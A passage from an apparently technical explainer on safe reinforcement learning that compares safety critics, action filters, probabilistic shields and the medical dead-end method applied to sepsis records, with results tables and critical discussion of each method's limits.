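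The sum of violations is also easier to learn from than the worst violation. If the robot avoids a small collision but still has a larger one later in the run, the sum falls by the amount it avoided. The worst violation stays the same, so a score based on it does not reflect the improvement in the robot's earlier actions.

Their method, RESPO, has to know which states are beyond saving. It learns a number p(s), the estimated probability that even the safest policy would do damage from there, and trains the policy to maximise

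(1 − p) × future reward − p × future damage

while an adjustable multiplier pushes future damage to zero wherever safety is possible. The network for p has to learn more slowly than the policy. If it learns too fast, p measures the risk of the current, imperfect policy. If it learns too slowly, the multiplier may grow very large in the meantime. In tests, both mistakes made the policy too cautious and reduced its reward.

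Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven constrained methods on six simulated tasks, including driving to a goal and flying a drone in a circle. RESPO generally earned the most reward of the constrained methods with few violations, and none on a running task with a speed limit. On a task with buttons and moving obstacles, a method that constrains the worst violation earned slightly more reward than RESPO but did more than three times as much damage. Replacing the sum of violations in RESPO with the worst violation sharply increased total damage. An ordinary multiplier with a limit of zero did little damage but earned almost no reward.

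Zhang and colleagues return to the worst violation, and their reason is easy to see in the case they care about most, a robot that someone has pushed towards a bystander. Their system, FAITH, has one network that proposes an action a₀ for the task and another that corrects it. They train the correcting network to choose an action a that minimises

‖a − a₀‖² + λ max{ 0, Q(s, a) + δ }

where Q is the predicted worst violation, positive when damage is coming, and δ is a safety margin. If a safe action exists and λ is large, the network makes roughly the smallest change that gets there. If none exists, the second term is positive for every action, and a large λ pushes the choice towards the least harmful one. The chosen action's predicted harm is within W²/λ of the lowest possible, where W is the largest distance between any two actions, provided the network solves the problem exactly.

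The first test of FAITH used a point that moves along a line and must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, while the reward encourages it to move outwards. Because its braking is limited, the point cannot avoid crossing the limits from about one random start in twelve. FAITH kept it inside the limits from all the remaining starts, with a return of −220.6 compared with −219.4 for the mathematically best controller. When crossing was unavoidable, FAITH's average overshoot matched the best controller's. However, these results depended on λ, and almost no run was safe when its maximum value was cut to a quarter. Designers who keep safety out of the reward may therefore still have to choose how much weight to give it elsewhere in the system.

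The main test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. It had to follow walking commands without any part of its body entering a protected area, and in a second version it was also pushed at the start. The table gives results from 4,096 runs. The rival filter uses a simplified model of the robot's motion, and the table shows its safest settings along with one that is less safe but earns more reward.

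| Method | Walking: safe runs | Walking: reward | Push: safe runs | Push: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Simplified model, strictest setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Simplified model, looser setting | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

On the walking task, FAITH earned about as much reward as the looser filter and had 2 unsafe runs compared with 12. After a hard push, the robot fell away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance, which explains the lower reward. FAITH's share of safe runs was less than one percentage point higher than the strictest filter's, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also pushed a real robot and filmed it falling away from a stack of boxes, but report no failure rates for the hardware.

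### One score for reward and safety

FAITH keeps reward and harm in separate networks. Rao and colleagues also learn a safety score, but they use it to cap the value of the task. Leaving out the disturbances they add to make the policy robust, their equation is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g } + γ min{ r + E[ max Q(s′, a′) ], S(s, a) }

where g is the current distance to damage and S is the discounted distance score of the policy that Q produces. If an action promises a future reward of 50 but has a safety score of −2, the cap brings its value down to about −2. A safe action with a smaller reward then looks better, and the designer needs no multiplier.

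The cap can also get in the way. If a safe action has a safety score of 3, the learner cannot distinguish a future reward of 10 from one of 50. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the distance by a constant K, which has to be large enough to lift the cap above any possible reward. A sufficient value is

K = (2 − γ) R / ( (1 − γ) m )

where R is the largest reward on one step and m is the lowest safety score that any safe policy can have in a state from which safety is possible. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and m = 0.1, K is 1,010. As m approaches zero, K grows without limit. So K is as hard to choose in advance as a fixed penalty. In practice, Rao and colleagues tune it by trial and set it as high as training allows, because very large values can make learning unstable.

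They tested the method on 11 simulated tasks, with five training runs per task and 300 test runs for each, while a second network tried to disturb the robot. The table shows five of the tasks. "Cost" is the average per test run.

| Task | Joint score: reward | Joint score: cost | Safety filter: reward | Safety filter: cost | PPO with multiplier: reward | PPO with multiplier: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
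| Hopper | 3,267 | 0.03 | 1,170 | 0.00 | 1,074 | 0.97 |
| Walker | 2,870 | 0.00 | 973 | 0.00 | 3,963 | 0.25 |
| Ant, speed limit | 941 | 0.00 | 674 | 0.05 | 113 | 0.89 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 2,238 | 0.00 | 1,152 | 0.00 | 2,296 | 0.36 |
| Walker, speed limit | 2,057 | 0.02 | 576 | 0.21 | 1,178 | 1.52 |

The joint score's average cost was at most 0.03 on all 11 tasks, and its reward was higher than the safety filter's on 10 of them. However, the tasks suit it. Eight involve a speed limit, where the distance to damage is easy to define and older methods also do fairly well. None involves steering around obstacles, which those methods struggled with most in earlier benchmarks. The multiplier methods also had to use a limit of zero, which their usual convergence proofs exclude.

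### When an untested action looks safe

Every unvisited entry in the barrier table is 0, so untested actions also count as safe there. If that is wrong for an action, the error stays in one entry until the learner tries the action. In a network, one error can affect many states, because the equations for v and b select the best next action.

Suppose damage is unavoidable from a state, and the learner has never tried ten of the actions available there. If the network has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly scoring each one as safe, independently of the others, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one looks safe. The minimum in the binary equation then picks that action's score, so the state looks safe too. Training passes this score back to the actions that lead to the state, and the learner may choose them even though damage will follow. This error becomes more likely as the number of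 untried actions grows.

If the learner then tries the action, the damage signal corrects the error, but only after an accident. The error lasts longer if the network uses the action only to compute targets and the learner never tries it. FAITH can have this problem because its targets use a backup network trained to find the action with the lowest predicted harm, while the robot mostly follows a different policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the backup network control some of the training runs to test its supposedly safe actions.

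When they left this out, the share of safe runs for the point on a line fell from 100 to 84 per cent on average. The mean and spread across the three training runs are consistent with two having no violations and one being safe only about half the time. For a simulated car driving in a circle, the share fell to 98 per cent. For the humanoid, they also penalised the backup network for choosing actions far from any in the record.

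Ju and colleagues train several critics from different random starting points. The critics' predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ elsewhere, so the software gives more weight to the most pessimistic ones. In the researchers' tests, the predictions differed more in unfamiliar conditions, and the combined safety score dropped before falls. The method can fail if all the critics make the same error, which is possible because they are trained on the same records.

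Overly pessimistic predictions can rule out a safe action. As with a false mark in the barrier table, the learner then never tries that action, so it never gets the evidence to correct the error.

### Which guarantees survive

None of the safety proofs in this section covers the trained networks. The theorem about the binary equation applies to scores that satisfy the equation in every state, but training can check only the states in the record. Rao and colleagues prove that, for a finite table and under several assumptions, their method converges to a safe policy with the highest possible reward. They acknowledge that using a network breaks the guarantee of staying in the safe region. By a theorem of Oh and colleagues, a perfect filter would not reduce FAITH's reward, but Zhang and colleagues say that discounting, a finite λ and learning errors leave their controller without a formal guarantee.

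Designers have only measured failure rates to rely on. Two of FAITH's 4,096 walks were unsafe, so its true failure rate in the same simulator could be as high as about 0.15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a robot making a thousand such walks a day would enter the protected area once or twice a day.

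## Blocking unsafe actions with a separate filter

A safety critic only predicts damage, so something else has to act on the prediction. One option is a safety filter, which checks each action the learner proposes and replaces it with a different one if it is unsafe. In the strictest version, the learner receives only the ordinary reward. The damage signal is used to build the filter and affects the learner only through the actions the filter replaces.

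Under the separation principle behind the barrier table, a learner can work out which actions are feasible without using rewards. Oh and colleagues prove a complementary result, that a learner that ignores safety completely can still find the best safe policy if the filter is good enough.

### What a perfect filter does

Oh and colleagues define Ω* as the largest set of states in which some policy can stay forever without failure, with probability one. An action is safe if every state it can lead to, however unlikely, is in Ω*.

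A perfect filter is a fixed rule φ that takes the state s and the proposed action a and returns the action to carry out. In every state in Ω*, it must satisfy two conditions:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever a is
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe

The first condition prevents accidents, and the second prevents needless interference. Neither specifies which safe action the filter should substitute.

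In the Ledge example, Ω* contains every state except Slope and the ground below it. The filter replaces "forward" at Ledge with "back" and changes nothing else. In a problem this small, the filter needs only the finished barrier table, because B* is 0 exactly for the safe actions.

To the learner, the filter is part of the environment. A walker that proposes "forward" at Ledge ends up at Start with a reward of 0, as if the path led there. Oh and colleagues call the environment with the filter included the filtered Markov decision process.

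### Why the learner can ignore safety

The theorem has three parts, and it assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every run starts in Ω*, and that rewards are bounded.

First, learning is safe. A run starts in Ω* and the filter carries out only safe actions, so every later state is in Ω* too. This holds whatever the learner proposes, so even random exploration can't cause an accident.

The second part is that learning converges. The filter never changes, so the filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards. An algorithm that converges on all such processes also converges on this one, provided its usual conditions hold, such as trying every action often enough. Q-learning is an example when the process is finite.

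The third part is that the result is optimal. Only safe actions get through the filter, by the first condition, and every safe action the learner proposes gets through, by the second. Choosing the best proposal therefore means choosing the best safe action, and the equation for the best values is the same in the filtered process as in the original problem restricted to safe actions. The equation has only one solution when the discount factor is below 1, so the best values are equal. A policy within ε of the best in the filtered process is also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as it keeps running through the same filter.

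The proof is short because most of it follows directly from the definition of a perfect filter. If the filter is too cautious, it breaks the second condition, and the third part of the theorem fails. Suppose the walker also has a path with a handrail that leads safely from Start to Goal in three steps, worth 8.1. A perfect filter allows this path, and the walker learns to use it. A filter that wrongly blocks it and substitutes "long" leaves the walker with 7.29, a loss of 10 per cent. More training can't recover the difference, because the walker never gets to take the path. If the filter wrongly blocked "short" instead, the walker would lose nothing, because the best safe route doesn't go that way.

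### A simulated car with two filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on the two earlier car tasks, driving to a goal and following a circle. They had no perfect filter, so they trained a distance critic and a backup policy for two million steps and used them to build two approximate filters.

The value-based filter compares the critic's score for the proposed action with a threshold. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and allows the action only if the car stops without a violation. Otherwise it carries out the backup policy's action. Every action it allows therefore comes with a tested plan for stopping, which the car follows if the next proposal fails the test. A stopped car stays safe because nothing else moves in these tasks.

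The car had no violations with the rollout-based filter in any of the five training runs on either task. It had some with the value-based filter, because the critic makes errors, but fewer than with the standard learner or CPO.

On the goal task, learners with either filter ended with about the same return as the standard, unfiltered learner. On the circle task, the learner with the rollout-based filter learned faster and ended with a clearly higher return. The theorem doesn't predict an advantage, since the best safe policy is also available to an unfiltered learner. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped exploration. The circle task rewards speed close to a wall, so an unfiltered learner wastes many of its attempts on crashes.

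The count of zero violations excludes any violations while the filter was being trained, which took 20 times as many steps as the goal task and 13 times as many as the circle task. Oh and colleagues do not report how often the car failed during those steps. They point out that one filter can serve any number of tasks, as long as the car's dynamics and the list of failures stay the same. The rollout-based filter also needs an accurate simulator whenever the car is running. Each check can take 100 simulated steps, so 100,000 steps of training can require about 10 million simulated steps.

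### Where the filter comes from

The main objection to the theorem is that it assumes a perfect filter, and getting one is the hard part of the problem. A learner with only a damage signal has to build the filter from past failures. In a small finite problem, the barrier table shows how to do this and what it requires. For robots, researchers have learned the filter from experience, queried a simulator, or written the safety condition by hand.

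*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* learns the filter with ordinary Q-learning while a second learner practises the task. The safety learner earns between 0 and 1 for each safe step, with more for being further from danger. If it enters an unsafe state at step t, the run ends with a penalty of

1 / ( γᵗ (1 − γ) )

The penalty grows with time to cancel the effect of discounting. With γ = 0.99, the penalty at step 200 is 746, which is worth 100 when discounted to the start of the run. The discounted rewards before it always add up to less than 100, so a doomed state has a negative value however far off the damage is. A safe state has a positive value, so the correct threshold is 0. Runs need a length limit because the penalty exceeds two million by step 1,000.

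The learned values were not accurate enough to use a threshold of 0. In a simulation of a car that had to drive around a central obstacle, the researchers used a threshold of 67.38, found by a search. All test runs were then safe, and the average return was 7.1, compared with 2.8 for a learner with an adjustable multiplier and −2.1 for one with a large fixed penalty. Higher thresholds gave more safety and less reward. With the same filter, a policy that chose actions at random was also safe on every run.

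The researchers then used the method to keep a soft robotic limb within 30 degrees of vertical. Their simulator's predictions were typically off by about 15 degrees, and they had to raise the threshold to 90, which made the filter very conservative. The filter also acts only after training, so it does not prevent damage while the two learners practise.

Zhao, He and Liu, in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, start from a simulator. They call their method model-free because it doesn't need the equations of motion, but it queries the simulator before every action, which a learner with only its own experience cannot do. The filter computes a safety index from the distance to an obstacle and the speed of approach, and accepts an action if the simulator shows that the index stays at or below zero (or falls, if it is already above zero). In its simplest form, and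 leaving out a fixed margin, the index is

k × closing speed − distance

and the design rule requires k to be at least the top speed divided by the strongest braking. For the car that brakes at 8 metres per second every second, with a top speed of 20 metres per second, k is 2.5 seconds. At top speed the filter then demands a gap of 50 metres, although the car can stop in 25. At half that speed it demands 25 metres, four times the stopping distance. The rule guarantees that a permitted action always exists, but it gives up a lot of safe states to do so.

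If the learner's proposal fails the check, the filter searches outwards from it in several directions and uses the nearest safe action it finds. In Safety Gym, robots with this filter had no violations and earned 95 per cent (±9 points) as much reward as other safe methods. They earned less as Zhao and colleagues raised k. With three search directions, the robot earned only 74 per cent of what it earned with ten. The choice of replacement therefore mattered in these tests, although in theory it shouldn't, because the learner can learn to propose the best safe action itself. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that only one obstacle is ever close enough to matter.

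A control barrier function is a safety condition that an engineer writes by hand. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use one to train a humanoid robot. Let h be the robot's distance from an obstacle, measured between their edges. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

so the robot has to approach more slowly as it gets closer. With α = 1 per second, it may approach at 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.5 from half a metre away. If it proposes a higher speed, the filter reduces only the part of the motion towards the obstacle. This takes one line of arithmetic, and so it is fast enough for thousands of simulated robots at once. But the condition treats the robot as a point that can change its velocity instantly, which a humanoid can't do. It also covers only one kind of hazard. For climbing stairs, the engineers wrote a second condition that keeps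 the swinging foot away from the edge of the next step.

### Provable safety in ten dimensions

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) describes a filter that is meant to be less cautious but still provably safe. It assumes that the equations of motion are known. Engineers can usually prove that a simple controller keeps a robot safe in a small region, for example near level flight. The filter uses the equations to check that a backup policy can return the robot to that region in time without a violation, and it allows only actions that keep this return possible. The backup policy doesn't need its own proof, because the filter checks where it leads each time. A poor backup policy makes the filter more cautious but no less safe.

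The backup policy learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for returning to the region safely and quickly. The main test used a simulated quadrotor whose state contains 10 numbers. It had to follow a vertical loop that reached 3.5 metres while staying below a 3-metre ceiling, so no safe policy could follow the loop exactly. Each method was trained 10 times, and each result was tested on 1,000 runs.

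| Method | Safe runs | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Large fixed penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Adjustable multiplier | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Hand-written barrier function | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Filter with a hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Filter with a learned backup policy | 100% | 0.59 m |

The last two rows show that a more cautious filter makes tracking worse. Both filters were completely safe, but the learned backup policy could return the quadrotor to the safe region from 84 per cent of the relevant states, compared with 60 per cent for the hand-designed one. As a result, the filter with the learned policy had less than half the tracking error. The barrier function did badly partly because it could use only the quadrotor's thrust, not its ability to turn, to stay below the ceiling.

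Yun and colleagues could compare their filter with the true Ω* in a simpler lane-keeping task with three state variables. When they allowed more time for recovery, their safe set covered 98 per cent of Ω* on the cross-section they checked, which is close to the perfect filter in the theorem. The same comparison isn't possible for the quadrotor because computing Ω* takes too long in ten dimensions. The proof also applies only to the equations that model the quadrotor, so it doesn't cover a real one that moves differently.

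### Filters that accept some risk

When the dynamics are unknown, a filter can limit the probability of damage instead of ruling it out. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) lets the designer set the largest acceptable chance ε of a violation in a run and divide it into an allowance for each step. Its filter, called a shield, permits an action if the backup policy's chance of a later violation is below the current allowance. Otherwise the backup policy acts. If the allowances add up to at most ε, the chance of a violation over the whole run is also at most ε.

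With known transition probabilities, the shield can calculate these risks exactly. Goodall and Belardinelli compared this version with an earlier method, ProbShield, on four small tasks. Their learner earned more reward on all four, for example 26.3 compared with 19.0 on a grid with coloured bombs. On one task its measured safety was 95.1 per cent, below the required 96 but within measurement error. ProbShield is stronger in theory because it never rules out the best policy that meets the overall limit, but it gives the learner a much larger set of actions to search.

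If the learner has to estimate the probabilities, the guarantee becomes expensive. The required number of visits to each state and action grows as

( H / ε′ )² × |S|

leaving out a logarithm, where H is the number of steps within which danger shows itself and ε′ is smaller than the allowance for one step. A limit of 1 per cent over 100 steps allows 0.01 per cent per step. With H = 10, the first factor is then at least ten billion. The guarantee doesn't cover damage during those visits. In the experiments, learned shields met the target on almost every task by the end of training, so the formula is probably very loose.

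*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks whole behaviours, such as "drive to the next junction", instead of single actions. A written set of rules gives the probability that each step is safe, and a critic learns the probability that the whole behaviour is safe. If each of five steps has a 98 per cent chance of being safe, the whole behaviour has only about a 90 per cent chance. A filter that looks one step ahead would miss this accumulated risk.

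On a large street map with pedestrians and a military zone, a learner that trained the critic while learning had 87 per cent fewer violations than one without a shield and 83 per cent fewer than one with an adjustable multiplier. However, Ascari and colleagues assume that the rules are correct and the sensors are free of noise. Their shield also makes risky choices less likely but does not forbid them. If a learner would otherwise choose equally between a behaviour that is 90 per cent safe and one that is 10 per cent safe, it still picks the less safe one a tenth of the time when shielded.

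### Credit for an action the learner did not choose

When a filter replaces the learner's action, the learner receives the result of an action it didn't propose. The software must attribute that result to either the proposed action or the executed one.

Suppose a walker has trained on the ledge without a filter or a penalty. Its table gives 8.1 for "short" and 7.29 for "long" at Start, and 9 for "forward" at Ledge. The designer then adds a perfect filter. The walker takes the short way, proposes "forward", and ends up back at Start because the filter substitutes "back". It repeats this forever and earns nothing. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* warns of this kind of deadlock when the task and safety conflict strongly, because the method's two learners train independently.

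Whether more training helps depends on which action the software credits. If it credits the action the walker carried out, it updates "back" and leaves "forward" at 9, so the short way still looks best and the loop never ends. If it credits the proposed action, the entry for "forward" falls each time the walker returns to Start without a reward. Once that entry is below 8.1, "short" is worth less than 7.29, and the walker takes the long way. The theorem relies on this second rule, which treats the filter as part of the environment.

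Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this rule isn't enough when the shield is still learning. Early on, the shield may let through an unsafe action that earns a lot of reward, and the learner may keep proposing it after the shield has started to block it. They give every rejected action a value of zero instead. On the ledge, the learner ends up taking the long way under either rule, but it learns to do so sooner when rejected actions are worth zero. Their proof requires rewards that are never negative. If a robot loses 1 point on every step, zero is better than anything it can earn, so it will keep proposing the rejected actions.

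Crediting the proposed action keeps the walker from learning that going forward is dangerous. At Ledge, "forward" and "back" both end up worth 6.561, since both lead to Start. If someone removes the filter, the walker is as likely to choose one as the other. Yang and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They trained it in four ways and tested it in 1,000 random layouts.

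| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and a penalty for unsafe proposals | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The robot trained only with a filter did worse, once the filter was removed, than a robot with no safety training. The second robot had collided with things during training and received the ordinary penalty for it. Penalizing the robot for proposing unsafe actions solved most of the problem, but this puts safety back into the reward, so the designer again has to choose a weight for it. This penalty also worked nearly as well without the filter. The filter mainly sped up learning and prevented collisions during training.

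Yang and colleagues wanted a robot that could work without the filter because noisy sensors make filtering unreliable on a real humanoid. With no filter running, their robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high. But removing the filter also removes its guarantee, and the robot's success rate was only 92.7 per cent in the simpler simulation.

### Does filtering hold the learner back?

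Oh and colleagues describe two common complaints about filters: hard constraints during training limit how good the final policy can be, and a policy that doesn't account for the filter keeps triggering it, so the robot alternates between the task and the replacement actions. Yang and colleagues add that a filter can stop a complex robot from discovering new or efficient ways of moving.

The theorem answers the first complaint for a perfect filter, provided that the filtered learner is compared with the best safe policy. Comparing it with an unconstrained learner proves little. In the simulation with the central obstacle, the unconstrained car earned 46.4 and the filtered car 7.1, but the unconstrained car stayed safe in fewer than 2 per cent of runs.

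The filters that people can build for robots are imperfect, and their caution reduces reward, so Oh and colleagues go too far when they call the belief that filtering limits performance a misconception. Raising the threshold on the learned filter or k in the safety index lowered the return, and the quadrotor with the weaker backup policy tracked its loop less than half as accurately.

Training with the filter on addresses the second complaint. When Yun and colleagues added their filter only after training, the quadrotor was still safe on every run but followed the loop 41 to 45 per cent less accurately. When they trained with the filter and then removed it, no run was safe.

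The theorem doesn't cover the speed of learning, which matters for the third complaint. A filter may replace many different proposals with the same action. The learner then gets the same result for all of them, with no information about which was closest to being allowed. Yun and colleagues reduce this problem with a filter that lets the training algorithm calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the action carried out. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, filtering sped up learning on the circle task but made little difference on the goal task, where the shortest route was often safe.

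## Finding treatments to avoid in hospital records

Most of the learners described so far learn about damage by causing it. That is unacceptable in intensive care, so a learner there has to use the records of past patients. It does no damage while learning, but it also can't try a treatment to see what happens. If no doctor ever gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, the records don't contain the result.

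Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, searched hospital records for treatments to avoid, whereas earlier researchers had mostly looked for the best treatment. They argue that their aim is more realistic, because finding the best treatment requires knowing how all the alternatives would have turned out, while a history of bad outcomes can be enough to advise against a treatment. The damage signal arrives once per patient, at the end of the record, and is 1 if the patient died.

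### Dead ends

The method builds on *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), which deals with learners that can explore. A dead end is a state from which recovery is impossible, like Slope in the Ledge example. When outcomes are random, a state is a dead end if every course of action from it leads to a bad final state with probability one, after a finite but possibly random number of steps.

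The barrier function also marks states where damage is possible but not certain. In intensive care, it would eventually mark every state, since no treatment brings a very sick patient's risk of death to zero. A state is a dead end only if death is certain, so most states are not dead ends. The 2021 paper also defines the opposite, a rescue state, from which some sequence of treatments is certain to lead to recovery.

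### One value for death and one for recovery

The software learns two action values from the same records. For Q_D, the reward is −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step. For Q_R, the reward is +1 when a patient recovers and 0 at every other step. Neither uses discounting, so a dead end has a Q_D of exactly −1 whether death is four hours or two days away.

Because damage is not discounted here, distant damage counts in full, unlike in discounted safety critics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) presents a later method for learners that can experiment. That method discounts damage, so it has to assume that failure follows a dead end within a fixed number of steps and set its threshold accordingly.

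Fatemi and colleagues prove that −Q_D is the lowest achievable probability of death after a treatment. It is the sum of three probabilities: that the treatment leads to a dead end, that the patient dies at once, and that the patient dies later despite the best possible care. Here are two invented treatments for one patient:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to a dead end | 30% | 2% |
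| Immediate death | 10% | 1% |
| Later death despite the best care | 15% | 7% |
| Q_D | −0.55 | −0.10 |
| Q_R | 0.45 | 0.90 |

If every record ends in either death or recovery, the exact values satisfy Q_R = 1 + Q_D, so the second value adds no information. But networks trained on limited data make errors, so Fatemi and colleagues raise a flag only when both values are bad. This can catch an error in one network, but not an error that both learned from the same patients.

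### The security condition

The security condition limits how often a policy may choose a risky action:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 − (probability that a leads to a dead end or an immediate bad ending)

where π(s, a) is the probability of choosing a in state s. A treatment with an 80 per cent chance of leading to a dead end or immediate death may be chosen at most 20 per cent of the time. For treatment A the limit is 60 per cent, and for B it is 97 per cent.

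Nobody can read these probabilities directly from a record, because a record does not show when a patient entered a dead end. But −Q_D is always at least as large as the sum in the condition, so a policy that keeps π(s, a) at or below 1 + Q_D always meets the condition. This gives stricter limits of 45 per cent for A and 90 per cent for B.

The condition has odd consequences as a rule for choosing treatments. If A and B are the only options, a doctor who always chose B would break it. To meet it, the doctor would have to give A, the much worse treatment, to at least 3 per cent of such patients. The condition can also permit terrible policies. Suppose that 24 of 25 treatments each lead to a dead end 95 per cent of the time and the other is safe. Picking at random gives each treatment a 4 per cent chance, which is within the 5 per cent limit, but sends 91 per cent of patients into a dead end.

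The condition makes more sense for exploration, its original purpose, because a learner that has to keep trying actions can try the dangerous ones less often. *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), applies the limits to an exploring policy and starts every value at 0, so the learner may try an untested action freely. The sepsis study compared Q_D and Q_R with fixed thresholds and flagged the treatments that did not meet them, rather than using the limits to choose treatments.

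Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, a summary by the researchers, claims that the method "provably requires exponentially less data than the standard methods". The argument in the paper covers only a table in which every entry starts at −1, so the learner counts each untested treatment as fatal until the records show otherwise. This assumption is cautious, but it would rule out treatments that doctors rarely use. The argument does not cover neural networks, which the sepsis study used.

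### From hospital charts to flags

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Fatemi and colleagues used patient records from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital that covers 2001 to 2012. They included 19,611 adults, of whom 1,881 (9.6 per cent) died within 48 hours of their last recorded observation. Each record covers up to 72 hours around the presumed onset of sepsis, divided into four-hour blocks.

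Each block contains 44 measurements and patient details, such as heart rate, blood test results and age. The 25 possible treatments combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A single block gives little information about how a patient's condition will change, so a recurrent neural network learned to compress the history of measurements and treatments into 64 numbers by predicting the next block. Two further networks used these numbers as the state and estimated Q_D and Q_R for all 25 treatments.

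The researchers trained the networks on 75 per cent of the patients and reported results for another 20 per cent, which included 282 deaths. Because deaths are rare, they added two final steps from patients who died to every training batch of 64.

A treatment received a red flag if its Q_D was at or below −0.25 and its Q_R was at or below 0.75. Looser thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85 gave a yellow flag. To flag a patient's state, the software compared the median value over the 25 treatments with the same thresholds. A dead end is defined by the best available treatment, but the best of 25 uncertain estimates is often the highest only because it is an overestimate.

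These thresholds are far from the theoretical values. If Q_D were exact, a value of −0.25 would mean that the right care could still save three patients in four. In a small grid world with known dead ends, Fatemi and colleagues found that thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated nearly all the dead ends from other states. The hospital estimates are probably not accurate probabilities. Networks of this kind tend to be optimistic, while the extra deaths in each batch make the estimates more pessimistic. A red flag therefore means high risk compared with other patients, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading it as a mathematical dead end.

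They used histograms of the test patients' values to choose thresholds that kept both missed deaths and false alarms low. The error rates for those same patients may therefore be somewhat lower than they would be for new patients.

### How many patients had flags

The table shows the share of test patients with a red flag at various times before the end of their record.

| Hours before the end | State: died | State: survived | Treatment: died | Treatment: survived |
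|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

Red flags were rare among survivors and became steadily more common among the other patients as death approached. But even four hours before death, more than half of the patients who died had neither a red nor a yellow flag on their state.

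The false-alarm rates look tiny partly because there are so many survivors. Among 1,000 patients with the study's death rate, the 24-hour figures imply red treatment flags for about 12 who die and 5 who survive. A doctor also sees flags as they appear, without knowing how many hours are left. Fatemi and colleagues examined patients' first flags, red or yellow, in records with at least 24 hours before the flag and 16 hours after it. Of these patients, 74 died and 77 survived.

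A red flag that stays on is a stronger sign than a brief one. About a third of the patients who died had a flag that stayed red for about eight hours, compared with 0.5 per cent of survivors. In theory, a flag on a true dead end should stay on, because every later state is also a dead end. But only 5 per cent of the patients who died had a red flag throughout their last 24 hours, about half the share who had one 24 hours before death.

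### Sicker patients get different drugs

A flag on a patient's state is useful as long as it predicts death, because it can bring a doctor to the bedside sooner. But flagging a treatment implies that a different one would have been safer, which is a stronger claim that the records can't establish.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients each, one sicker than the other. Doctors can tell the groups apart, but the patients look identical in the records. A drug cuts everyone's risk of death by a fifth, from 50 to 40 per cent in the sicker group and from 10 to 8 per cent in the other. Doctors give it to 80 of the sicker patients and 20 of the rest. About 34 of the 100 patients who get the drug die, compared with 18 of the 100 who don't. A learner that estimated these rates perfectly would give the drug a Q_D of −0.34 and a red flag, although the drug lowers the risk of death for every patient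 who takes it. More records of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty in this estimate without correcting it.

Fatemi and colleagues offer evidence against this explanation. Before their first flag, patients who later died and patients who survived had similar Q values and similar SOFA scores, a standard measure of organ failure. The researchers conclude that the two groups were not inherently different. But the similarity is partly a result of aligning patients by their first flag, since no patient in either group could have had flagged values before that point. Patients with similar SOFA scores can also still differ in many ways that a doctor would notice.

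The estimated values fell sharply four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doctors gave much more fluid and vasopressor. Too much fluid can harm septic patients, so the treatment may have contributed to the decline. It is at least as plausible that doctors increased treatment because they saw patients getting worse.

Fatemi and colleagues also found that the treatments patients received had clearly lower estimated values than the fifth-best of the 25 options, and took this as a sign that better treatments were available. But errors in the estimates would produce some gap even if the choice of treatment made no difference. If all 25 treatments were equally good and each estimate had a typical random error of 0.1, independent of the others, the fifth-highest estimate would be about 0.09 above the true value. The errors are probably largest for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

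The claim that dead ends exist is even harder to test with records, because it concerns every possible course of treatment. With 25 options every four hours, there are about 244 million possible courses in a single day. Fatemi and colleagues say that doctors' and nurses' notes confirm the dead ends, and they print notes for three patients who died. The notes for two of them end with a move to comfort care. If a patient dies after active treatment stops, the death cannot show that continuing would have failed. A network trained on such records may partly learn when doctors and families give up hope.

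### Looking at the worst outcomes

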